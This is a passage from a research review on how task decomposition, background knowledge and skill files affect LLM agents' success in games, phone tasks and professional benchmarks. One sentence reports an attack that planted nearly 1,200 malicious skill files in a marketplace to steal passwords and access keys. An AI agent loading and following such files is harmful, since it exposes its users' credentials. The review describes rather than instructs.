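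### When smaller steps stop helping

Every division creates a handoff, where information can get lost or an error can pass to the next step unnoticed. These losses and errors can cancel the benefit of dividing the task. Suppose, for example, that five steps, each with an 80% success rate, can each be split into four smaller steps, each with a 95% success rate. One retry fixes any failure the system detects, but each step also has a 1% risk of an undetected handoff error.

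| | Five steps | Twenty smaller steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 33% | 36% |
| One retry per step | 82% | 95% |
| One retry per step, with handoff errors | 78% | 78% |

With perfect handoffs and retries, the smaller steps clearly work better. With a 1% error at each handoff, the advantage disappears.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot experiment, varied how finely a team of agents divided a cross-border tax problem. The agents coped with unavailable services at every level of division. But when the experimenters inserted a single false record in the correct format, accuracy fell at every level, most of all in the most finely divided systems, and the ranking of the systems reversed. A format check would not catch such a record, and an agent that sees only a small part of the case is probably less likely to notice that the record doesn't fit.

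Dividing a task also costs money. The same paper cites a research system from Anthropic in which a lead agent gave work to other agents. The system scored 90.2% higher, in relative terms, than a single Claude Opus 4 agent, but it used many more tokens, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation. There is no general rule for how large a step should be. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) calls this an open question, because large steps leave too much in the context at once and very small ones require constant summarising.

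### All the steps at once, or one at a time?

Giving an agent one instruction at a time keeps its context short, but it can hide information the agent needs. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving word problems, into small pieces and revealing them gradually. One problem was to work out how long Jay would take to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour if two melted every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and later messages gave the numbers one by one.

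Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from 90% with the complete instruction to 65% when it was split across several messages. When all the pieces came in a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the splitting itself did little damage. In a smaller test with two models, performance fell with as few as two messages. The models often guessed the missing details, answered too early and then kept to their first answer. They became much less consistent, while their best attempts got only slightly worse.

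The team also tried repeating earlier pieces, on four of the tasks.

| How the requirements arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

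Repetition helped, but even a full reminder at the end recovered only about half of the loss, probably because the earlier wrong answers were still in the context. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

Next-step instructions can still be appropriate. Laban and colleagues distinguish requirements that only make sense together from subtasks that someone can judge separately. A robot can follow "Open the toaster oven" without knowing what comes next, but "Two melt every 15 minutes" changes the answer to a question the model may already have answered. An agent should therefore get all the requirements at the start, even if it gets the steps one at a time, as the prompt format of π0.7 allows.

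How a task is divided can also affect comparisons between people and agents. In tests with several instructions, SIMA Team gave human players the whole list at the start but gave the agent each instruction only after it had completed the one before. This let the people prepare for later steps but left the agent with less to keep track of.

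## What does background knowledge add to a list of steps?

A fixed list of steps can't adapt to an unexpected situation, so an agent may also need background knowledge to work out new steps. Experiments on games, phones and computers show that such knowledge can help a lot, even when the agent already divides its task into steps. But agents often fail to apply rules they already have.

### The same task as steps and as facts

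*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) gives the example of crafting a stone pickaxe in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. An agent that doesn't know the game might plan to find stone, mine it and craft the pickaxe. The plan fails because players can get stone only by mining it with a pickaxe, so the agent has to make a wooden one first.

Suppose two agents have to make a stone pickaxe and know nothing about the game except what their prompts tell them. The first gets a list of steps: "Collect three logs. Make planks and sticks. Make a crafting table. Make a wooden pickaxe. Mine three blocks of stone. Make the stone pickaxe." The second gets facts: "Mining stone takes a pickaxe. A wooden pickaxe takes three planks, two sticks and a crafting table. A stone pickaxe takes three blocks of stone, two sticks and a crafting table. Planks,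 sticks and crafting tables come from wood, and wood comes from trees."

| Situation | Agent with only the list | Agent with only the facts |
|---|---|---|
| It has nothing, and trees are nearby | Follows the six steps | Has to work out the six steps |
| It already has a wooden pickaxe | Makes a second one | Skips that step |
| The wooden pickaxe breaks too early | Keeps hitting the stone by hand | Makes another one |
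| It starts in a desert | Looks for logs where there are none | Knows it needs trees, but not where to find them |

The facts work in more situations because they can generate the list. Let $I$ be the set of items the agent has, and $R(x)$ the materials and tools that item $x$ requires. Then

$$\text{plan}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{nothing} & \text{if } x \in I \\ \text{plan}(y) \text{ for each } y \in R(x), \text{ then get } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

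The six-step list is the result for an agent that starts with nothing. A different $I$ gives a different list from the same facts.

Agents need more than rules about what requires what. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent that has made its wooden pickaxe may wander over the surface without finding stone because it doesn't know that the best way to find it is to dig down. They call this a missing strategy, as opposed to a missing rule.

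*K2-Agent* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that writes a guide for each type of task from one human demonstration, then revises it after failures. Its first guide for recording audio under a given file name was too specific. It included the step of typing "presentation_fGwr.m4a", the name in the demonstration, so it failed when a task asked for another name. The second guide had a placeholder for the name but was too general for the app. It left out the step of deleting the default text in the field, so the agent saved files under garbled names. The third guide kept the placeholder and restored the missing step, along with descriptions of the buttons.

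On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, a single model succeeded 35.3% of the time without such guides and 58.6% with them. The paper doesn't say outright that this model had no further training, but this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the prompt. The complete system reached 76.1% with a second model that the team trained to tap and swipe. The guides mix facts about the app with the order of the steps, so the 23-point gain reflects both.

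### Early agents that read a wiki or a research paper

In 2023, two teams tested whether language models play a game better after reading about it. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2023) gave its agent passages from the Minecraft Wiki and the game's crafting recipes. For each item, GPT-3.5 extracted the required materials and tools from the relevant passages, plus up to three sentences of other information, such as the fact that mining iron ore requires at least a stone pickaxe. The system repeated this for each material and tool until none had further requirements, producing an ordered list of subgoals much as in the formula above. For each subgoal, a language model chose from actions such as "explore", "mine" and "dig down".

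The team added the agent's components one at a time and played 40 games with each version, with a limit of ten minutes per game.

| Version | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| With decomposition | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| With feedback on each action as well | 77.5% | 20% | 5% |
| With the wiki and recipes as well | 100% | 57.5% | 35% |
| With a memory of successful plans as well | 100% | 95% | 67.5% |

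Decomposition accounted for most of the improvement on the stone pickaxe, but the wiki and recipes mattered more for later items. Adding them raised the number of games in which the agent got a diamond from 2 to 14 out of 40, which is very unlikely to be chance (p-value of about 0.001). The wiki helped partly by giving the usual depth of diamonds, which a step like "mine a diamond" leaves out. The knowledge went into both the subgoals and the planner's prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better list and how much from carrying it out better. Adding plans that had worked before, which are lists of steps, produced a further gain of about the same size, so an agent that has the facts can still benefit from a good list.

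Hand-written scripts carried out all the actions, using exact data about the agent's surroundings. An agent that has to aim and dig by itself might gain less from the same facts.

*SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on Crafter, a simpler game that resembles Minecraft. Crafter came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was unlikely to know its rules. A language model selected the paragraphs useful for playing from the research paper that introduced the game, and summarised them. GPT-4 received this summary at every step, along with a text description of the screen. A player earns one point for each new achievement, up to 22, and gains or loses a little for changes in health.

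| Knowledge in the prompt | Average reward over five games |
|---|---|
| Summary of the whole paper | 12.3 |
| The same summary without one rule | 9.4 |
| Only the actions and their requirements | 8.2 |
| None | 0.5 |

Random actions earned 2.1 points, and human experts earned 14.3. GPT-4 did no better than random actions without the paper but came fairly close to the experts when it had the paper.

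The second version omitted the rule that the player must stand near a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe, which 11 later achievements depend on. The agent tried to make the pickaxe without a table, failed, and found the requirement after a few guesses. It lost time but corrected its plan, because the rest of its knowledge still applied. The agent also never placed a stone, an achievement that random play reaches easily, because the paper doesn't describe placing one as useful.

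### Asking a person who knows the game

Wang and colleagues tested a newer Minecraft agent on 15 tasks. A general language model, Qwen-plus, planned the steps, and a separate model controlled the character from the screen image alone. Without help, the agent succeeded 100% of the time on easy tasks, 64% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones such as crafting a stone pickaxe. It never succeeded on chained tasks such as mining iron ore. The team attributes the failures mainly to two problems with the planner. It lacked basic rules of the game, so its plans had the character mining stone with bare hands, and it gave instructions that were impossible to follow in the character's location, such as gathering wood in a desert.

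Ten people with Minecraft experience then helped the agent when it got stuck. In the simplest version, the person read a log of the agent's actions and wrote advice, which raised success to 86% on medium tasks and 68% on hard ones. In the full version, another language model questioned the person and turned the answers into a plan, which raised success to 96% and 82%. These results combine all the hard tasks, so it isn't clear how often the agent mined iron with help.

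The full method uses reinforcement learning to teach the questioning model how to use outside information, although the training questions had nothing to do with Minecraft. The 68% is therefore the better estimate of what prompting alone can do. If a third of the tasks were hard, the untrained and trained versions succeeded in 34 and 41 of 50 runs, a difference that could well be chance. Training more clearly reduced the time a person spent on each hard task, from 310 seconds to 79.

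Even the 68% reflects more than background knowledge. The person saw where the agent was stuck and could name the one fact or step that mattered at that moment, much like the coaches in the robot experiments. The software could also turn advice like "get out of the desert" into a prepared movement. Wang and colleagues argue that a wiki can't replace the person's advice, because its text isn't based on what the agent is doing, in this case wandering on the surface. But a document could include the advice to dig down, just as the wiki included the depth of diamonds. The person mainly adds the judgement that the agent needs this advice now.

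### Rules that no model could guess

Language models are trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, so it is hard to tell what a prompt adds to their knowledge. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using invented rules. The benchmark has 110 computer tasks and 50 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Each task has one goal and three versions of a rule for reaching it, as in these examples.

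| Goal | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite three notification drafts | First letter lowercase, the rest uppercase | First letter uppercase, the rest lowercase | Every word capitalised |
| Open a safe cell on each Minesweeper board | The one with the lowest sum of neighbouring clues | The one with the most unopened neighbours | The one nearest the upper-left corner |
| Load four blocks into a box in order | Red, yellow, blue, green | Red, green, blue, yellow | Green, blue, yellow, red |

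The agent receives the rule as text or as a video of a person applying it. The team also tested three models given only the goal, on a subset of 37 computer tasks and 17 robot tasks.

| Model | Computer, no rule | Computer, rule as text | Robot, no rule | Robot, rule as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.4% | 67.6% | 0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.7% | 24.3% | 0% | 17.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.1% | 21.6% | 0% | 0% |

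The few successes without a rule were lucky guesses. For example, one model opened the first safe Minesweeper cell in reading order, which happened to fit the rule on all three boards.

These near-zero rates follow from the design, since nothing in the model's training or on the screen identifies the right rule. They also depend on the kind of rule. In Crafter, an agent can't make a pickaxe without a table, so it can discover that rule by trying. But an application accepts a notification in any letter case, so the agent gets no sign when it chooses the wrong one. Rules like the one about letter case are closer to a user's preferences than to facts about how the environment works, and an agent can learn them only from someone who knows them.

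*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports an even larger effect. In invented game worlds, a note of at most 300 characters raised a model's success rate from 0.6% to 95.8%. But the experimenters kept a world only if the model succeeded in at least eight of ten runs with the note and at most two of ten without it, which guaranteed a large gain. The result therefore shows that a few facts can be enough, but not how often this happens. Several notes that stated every rule still failed this check until the experimenters reworded them.

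### Knowledge from a video

A demonstration shows the steps for one situation, and the viewer has to infer the rule behind them. On 13 of the computer tasks in ICLWorld, Liu and colleagues gave agents either a video demonstration or the rule as text, and tested them both in the situation from the video and in a new instance of the same task. With video, the four weaker models succeeded 84.6% of the time in the same situation and 46.2% in the new one. With text, they succeeded about 58% and 54% of the time. Text was therefore slightly better than video when the models couldn't simply copy the steps. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded more than 85% of the time in both situations with video, so they had apparently learned the rule.

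*V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared videos with text in 37 games and control problems. In the basic condition, the text covered only what a video can't show, such as hidden scoring rules. In the detailed condition, experts also described the game's mechanics and good strategies. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Basic text | Basic text and video | Detailed text | Detailed text and video |
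|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 44.8 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 41.2 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 29.9 | 37.0 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 30.7 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

With basic text, videos helped three of the four models. With detailed text, the videos made almost no difference, which suggests that the text already contained most of what the models could learn from them. Neither the videos nor the detailed text raised any score by more than about seven points, while people given the videos and basic text scored 83.6. Missing knowledge therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap between these models and people.

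Watching a video sometimes made models perform worse. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, models did well using what they already knew about physics, but after watching a video they could misjudge the pole's angle and lose control. The video was useful in Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that moves less intuitively, because it helped models see how their actions affected the motion.

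Fan and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether agents had learned and applied what the videos showed. This judge agreed with human judges on 95% of decisions. Three models applied the demonstrated rules in 70% to 84% of cases, but applied the demonstrated strategies, such as timing and choice of target, in only 14% to 32%. If the same holds in Minecraft, an agent that watches a good player is more likely to learn that mining stone requires a pickaxe than to learn when to dig down.

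### Knowing a rule and acting on it

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model can describe a correct solution but not carry it out. To measure such a gap, Liu and colleagues asked each agent a multiple-choice question about the rule after it watched the video and before it acted. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation so the question couldn't influence the run.

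GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks correctly and succeeded in 57.7% of the runs. For robot tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. Across the three models tested, the agent identified the rule but failed the task in 53% to 69% of all combinations of task and rule. Agents rarely succeeded after a wrong answer (6% or less), so knowing the rule seems necessary but far from sufficient.

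These percentages probably overstate how often an agent understands a rule but doesn't follow it. Recognising the right answer among several options is easier than stating the rule unaided. A run also counts as a failure if the agent follows the rule but can't finish the rest of the task. Across the benchmark, about a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's failed computer runs earned partial credit for steps that applied the rule correctly. In one robot run, the agent named the right order for the four blocks and started with the right one, but the block didn't settle into place. The agent gave up after several attempts to grip it again. It needed to move more precisely, and explaining the order further wouldn't have helped. Lumine's hint about freezing water left a similar problem, since the agent still had to cross the ice.

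Wu and colleagues, who built the phone agent, divide the problem along these lines. They use "know-what" for knowledge that people can write down, such as the order of steps or the meaning of an icon, and "know-how" for skills that come from practice. They found it hard to put into words exactly where to tap on an unmarked dial, or how to keep swiping until a list ends, so they trained a separate model for the movements.

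Agents also fail to apply what they know in games where each move is a simple choice, so poor movement can't explain every case. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), a card with the rules of each puzzle raised the share of rules that an agent could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In one puzzle, the player moves screws between holes to release boards, and filling the last empty hole ends the level unless the move frees a board. An agent can know this rule and still fill the last hole by mistake, because it also has to predict whether the move will free a board. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to trap a cat by placing walls. It wrote down the sound principle of sealing the exits that several escape routes share, but it placed its walls too late, and the cat reached the edge by step 11.

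Sometimes the agent has the fact but fails to use it. In the Crafter experiments, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer nine questions before each action, about nearby objects, requirements and priorities. When every earlier answer stayed in the prompt, the model could state that it needed a wooden pickaxe for the stone ahead and then fail to use that answer when it chose an action. Its average reward was 4.3, compared with 12.3 when each question came with only the answers it depended on, although all the facts from the research paper were available in both cases.

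If an agent has the facts but doesn't use them, naming the next step may help more than adding facts. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) compared the two on situations from AlfWorld, a household text game. A fast model could answer questions about the current state almost perfectly. Telling it the next subgoal improved its choice of action by 16 points, more than any number of additional facts could. Zhu and colleagues' diamond-hunting agents, in contrast, already had subgoals and gained from the facts they lacked.

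### Why one rule per task overstates rule-following

An agent can also appear to follow a rule when it is doing what it would have done anyway. If the rule is to capitalise every word and the model already tends to do that, its success doesn't show that the rule had any effect. The three versions in ICLWorld require different behaviour in the same situation, so an agent that always acts from habit can satisfy at most one of them.

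With the rule shown on video, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 48.6% of the 37 computer tasks under rule A, 48.6% under rule B and 75.7% under rule C. It succeeded under all three rules on only 37.8% of the tasks. A benchmark with only rule C would have given it twice the score of one that required success under all three.

Part of this drop occurs because succeeding under all three rules is harder than succeeding under one. If success under each rule were independent, the agent would succeed under all three on about 18% of tasks. If it succeeded under A and B on exactly the same tasks, and also succeeded on those tasks under C, the figure would be 48.6%. The actual figure of 37.8% is closer to 48.6%, so the agent followed rules fairly consistently on the tasks it could do at all. Most of the drop from 75.7% came from the lower success rates under rules A and B.

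Some rules were harder because they conflicted with the model's habits or with what was on the screen. In 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles, models succeeded far more often when told to maximise the score than when told to keep the largest tile in a corner. When labelling problems by difficulty, they followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even. But no rule was hardest for every model. On the computer tasks, Rule C was the easiest for GPT-6 Astra and the hardest for the other two models. A benchmark with one rule per task could therefore also distort comparisons between models.

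## How much do written procedures help computer-using agents, and when do they hurt?

Experts can write the steps of a procedure and the facts behind them into a skill file that a computer-using agent loads when it needs help. In a benchmark of 87 professional tasks, good files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. That gain probably overstates the usual benefit, because the organisers looked for tasks where files help. In another test, on programming tasks, files describing a code repository made no clear difference. Files can also make an agent fail, typically when they suit the task in general but contain a detail that is wrong for it.

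### How an agent finds and uses a skill file

An agent may have many skill files but read only a few. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that four harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, broadly share.

1. At the start of a session, the harness scans certain folders for skill files and puts only their names and short descriptions in the model's context.
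2. The model decides from the descriptions whether any file applies to the task.
3. If one does, the harness loads that file's main text.
4. The model opens the file's reference material and runs its scripts as it needs them.

The files therefore take up little space until the model opens one, but the model can also miss a useful file. For example, an agent with a set of river measurements may not open a file on estimating flood risk if its description is "useful statistics".

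*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million files in public collections, up from 37,000 in January 2026. A file's main text is typically about 1,200 tokens long, and the average file scored 6.2 on the paper's 12-point quality scale. Some files are malicious. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that placed nearly 1,200 of them in a marketplace to steal passwords and access keys.

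### Success with and without files

SkillsBench has 87 tasks from eight fields, and 81 of them would take a specialist without AI at least an hour. A task counts as solved only if the agent's work passes every check in a test program. Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each a model in a particular harness. Each configuration tried every task three times with the files and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total.

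All 18 configurations did better with files. The average gain was 16.6 percentage points, and individual gains ranged from 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The gain also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 improved by 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

| Field | Gain (points) | Without files | With files | Tasks |
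|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

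Natural science and mathematics started from similar success rates, so room to improve doesn't explain why their gains differ. Li and colleagues think files help most where training data contains few descriptions of the right procedure. Models have been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, but probably on much less about processing measurements from a particular scientific instrument. The ranking is only approximate because there are so few tasks per field.

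When files were available, the agents opened at least one of a task's files in about 73% of runs, ranging from 46% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 99% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. In OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a file in 54% of runs and succeeded in 69% of those. The published figures imply that it succeeded in about 34% of the remaining runs, almost exactly its rate with no files installed. It may have opened files on more suitable tasks, so this comparison doesn't prove that the files caused the whole difference. But in Google's own harness, the same model opened files in 90% of runs, and its overall success rate with files was eight points higher than in OpenHands.

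### Tasks that no agent solved without a file

On four tasks, all 54 runs without files failed, and most runs with files succeeded.

| Task | Successes without files | Successes with files | What helped in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect intrusions in a network | 0 of 54 | 44 of 54 | The right data source and a quirk in its format |
| Analyse the holdings of hedge funds | 0 of 54 | 37 of 54 | A working script with suitable settings |
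| Parse the structure of a 3D scene | 0 of 54 | 32 of 54 | The exact output format that the tests check |
| Schedule factory jobs around machine downtime | 0 of 54 | 30 of 54 | A condition that every valid schedule must meet |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, even though they are among the most extreme of 87. They are much stronger evidence than Lumine's single success on the frozen water. After 54 straight failures, the upper bound on the average success rate across the configurations is about 5%. The evidence for any one configuration is weaker, because each made only three attempts without files, and three failures leave an upper bound of 63%.

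The files supplied a mixture of facts, steps and tools. In the hedge fund task, agents without the file either couldn't find the right regulatory filings or misread their tables. The file gave instructions for looking up the filings, reading them and comparing one quarter with another. In another task, agents had to use river measurements to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a file, they improvised statistical methods and succeeded once in 54 runs. With a file that gave the US Geological Survey's method and the functions that calculate it, they succeeded 37 times. The agents could evidently do the calculation but hadn't known which one to choose.

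Gains this large could also arise if the files contained the answers. Li and colleagues therefore required contributors to write each file for a whole class of problems, independently of the benchmark. An automatic check rejected files that included a task's file names, special constants, expected outputs or exact solution commands. Human reviewers also looked for shortcuts, and the task instructions didn't specify which file to use. The files could still give some help with the tests. The file for the 3D task, for instance, contained a format requirement that the test program checked, so an agent without the file could parse the scene but fail because it didn't know how to present its results.

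Success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, but by at most 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54. Even a drop from four successes to none would have a p-value of about 0.12, so no single decline is clearly different from chance. The team compared the records of individual runs and found plausible causes. Some files recommended a heavier method than the task needed, replaced a better approach the model would otherwise have used, or directed the agent to a tool it couldn't debug.

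### Tasks chosen because files help

The average gain of 16.6 points depends on which tasks entered the benchmark. Contributors had to submit tasks that were significantly easier with the files. Reviewers ran each task with and without them, and rejected those that showed no measurable difference or that agents could solve without guidance. Only 87 of 400 submissions passed all the reviews.

Such a rule makes sense for a benchmark that compares ways of using files, since a task on which files make no difference provides little information. But it makes the average gain overstate how much files help on tasks in general. If reviewers had rejected one task on which files made no difference for every task in the benchmark, the average gain across accepted and rejected tasks would be 8.3 points. Rerunning the accepted tasks removes the effect of lucky trial runs, but it doesn't change the mix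 of tasks.

The files were also unusually good. Li and colleagues took them from the top quarter on their quality scale, and those in the benchmark averaged 10.1 out of 12. The 16.6 points are therefore best read as the benefit of good files on tasks that suit them.

The comparison also lacks a control with irrelevant text of the same length, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Extra text alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 0 to 44 successes in detecting intrusions, and files the agents wrote themselves lowered success. But without such a control, we can't say which part of a file helped.

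### Which models benefit most?

In SkillsBench, weaker models did not consistently gain more from written procedures. If we rank the 18 configurations by their success rate without these procedures, the weakest six gained 17.2 points on average, the middle six 19.2 and the strongest six 13.4. Individual results varied much more than these averages. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest starting rate and the smallest gain, while GPT-5.5 in OpenHands had the highest starting rate and still gained 15.8 points.

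*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev et al., 2026) tested 13 models on AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks in six professional roles. Each model received the task and the relevant file in a single prompt, so it didn't have to find the file, and it had no tools or second attempt. On tasks for engineers who build applications with language models, the small model Gemma 4 E4B gained 14.2 points, from 15.3% to 29.5%, while GPT 5.4 gained only 3.1.

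On data science tasks, however, the order was reversed, with GPT 5.4 gaining 13.0 points and Gemma gaining 4.0. Across all roles, Gemma gained 4.6 points and GPT 5.4 gained 2.5. The two small models in the test gained 3.8 points on average, the six medium ones 2.3 and the five large ones 2.8, so the gains did not rise or fall steadily with model size. All these figures use the better of two files, one written by people and one by a language model, so they are somewhat larger than either file alone would produce.

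The average gain in AFTER was only 2.8 points, about a sixth of that in SkillsBench. Many of AFTER's skill files cover common subjects such as databases and spreadsheets, which models already know well. The models also couldn't run a script or correct a mistake, so they couldn't use some of what a skill file normally offers.

A model probably benefits most from a written procedure when it doesn't already know the procedure but can carry it out. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents followed about 500 real skill files. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88 out of 100, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax 2.7 scored between about 57 and 60. A language model did the scoring, and the team works for Tessl, which runs a registry of such files. Poor compliance may help explain Flash Lite's small gain in SkillsBench,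 but it can't fully explain it, because Kimi and MiniMax had similarly low compliance scores and gained 20.6 and 16.8 points there.

### Wrong details in relevant files

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how files cause harm by looking for tasks that an agent failed with one file but completed without it or with a different file. They used Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from SkillsBench and a collection of software engineering tasks. For each original file, they also collected up to five public files with similar descriptions. After removing unclear and duplicate cases, they assigned one cause to each of the remaining 125 failures.

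| How the file led to failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent did a required part incorrectly | 46 |
| It left out a required part | 36 |
| It put its output in the wrong place | 24 |
| It worked with different software or settings from those in the final test | 13 |
| It spent too long on the procedure and didn't finish | 4 |
| The file didn't apply to the task | 2 |

In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to express net exports as a percentage of GDP. With one file, it calculated a plain ratio, so every value was 100 times too small. With another, it multiplied by 100 and passed. In a different task, the agent had to make several of a program's settings adjustable. The example in the file covered some of them but not the choice of language model, which the agent also left out. In both failures, the file dealt with the right subject, but the agent followed it too closely where the task required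 something else. Naming a wrong step had a similar effect on the stalled kitchen robots.

Only 38 of the 125 cases compare a file with no file. In the other 87, the agent failed with one file and succeeded with another, which shows that the first file was worse than the second, but not that it was worse than no file. Some cases may also be due to chance. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task, with or without the file, will fail with it and succeed without it in a quarter of paired runs. The team read the records of each run to exclude such cases, but this requires judgement. The counts also don't show how often files do harm, because the team searched for failures.

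The purpose of a file matters as well as its accuracy. Belikova and colleagues adapted a file on handling PDFs for two professional roles. The version for project managers raised the agent's score on their tasks by 11.7 points, and the version for data scientists raised it on theirs by 6.2. Swapping the two versions lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. A project manager may want a summary, while a data scientist wants the numbers in the tables, so advice that suits one can mislead an agent working for the other.

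Files can waste effort even when the agent succeeds. Dong, Gao and colleagues found 182 pairs of successful runs in which one file increased both the time and the tokens used, and at least doubled one of them. In 114 pairs, the agent did unnecessary work, mainly repeated testing. In 46, the file's extra text added tokens to each call to the model, and in 22 the agent had to repair software that the file had led it to use. In SkillsBench, however, Claude Opus 4.8 cost less with files, averaging $14.02 per run compared with $22.70 without them.

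### Irrelevant files

Only two of the 125 failures came from files that didn't apply to the task, but this doesn't show that irrelevant files are harmless. They had little chance to cause a failure, because the team had kept only public files with descriptions similar to the original and the agent could ignore them.

*Skill or Skip?* (2026) tested this more directly by adding irrelevant files to a list of 18. The agent's success rate was 24.2% with the original list, 24.2% with ten more files, 25.4% with 20 more and 21.4% with 50 more. The last result is 2.8 points below the original and may be chance. If the drop was real, the longer list itself must have distracted the model, because it never opened any of the 50 added files. The developers had trained this model to open files selectively, so other models may be easier to mislead.

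### Length and level of detail

SkillsBench contains some evidence that long files work less well. Tasks with one file gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the most text gained only 0.7. But each group contains different tasks, and the ones that need more documentation may benefit less for other reasons. Five tasks are also too few for a firm conclusion.

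*Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) avoided the first problem by rewriting the files for the same 30 SkillsBench tasks at several levels of detail. One version contained only principles and decision rules, another a general procedure, and a third a checklist of concrete steps. A fourth added a worked example to the general procedure. Two models tried each task five times under each condition, for 1,800 runs.

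| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original file | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| Principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| General procedure | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| General procedure with an example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Checklist of steps | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Every version of the file raised success by 18 to 36 points compared with no file. The differences between versions were small and uncertain. Success with the checklist was 0.7 points higher than with principles for GPT-5.5 (95% interval −10.0 to 12.0) and 6.7 points lower for DeepSeek (−14.7 to 0.7). Adding an example changed success by about a point. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than roughly 8 to 16 points, so the level of detail could still have a smaller effect.

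Xu and Wu varied the level of detail rather than length as such. Their results suggest that, at least on these tasks, the information in a file matters more than how specific its wording is. In the experiments on robot policies, by contrast, changing a single verb could turn success into failure. General language models are probably less sensitive to wording because they have learned from far more varied text.

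### Files about a code repository

Many programmers give their agents another kind of written guidance, a file called AGENTS.md (or CLAUDE.md in Claude Code) that describes a code repository and how to work in it. The harness loads this file at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't choose whether to open it.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four coding agents on two sets of tasks. The first set had 300 tasks from popular repositories, for which the agents generated the files. The second had 138 tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written their own files. Generated files lowered success by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while developers' files raised it by 2.4% on the second. None of these changes was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than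 generated ones (p = 0.04). Generated files also increased the average cost by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the added cost. But overviews of the repository did not help them find the relevant code sooner. File length had no significant effect on the results, and neither did removing particular kinds of content from the generated files.

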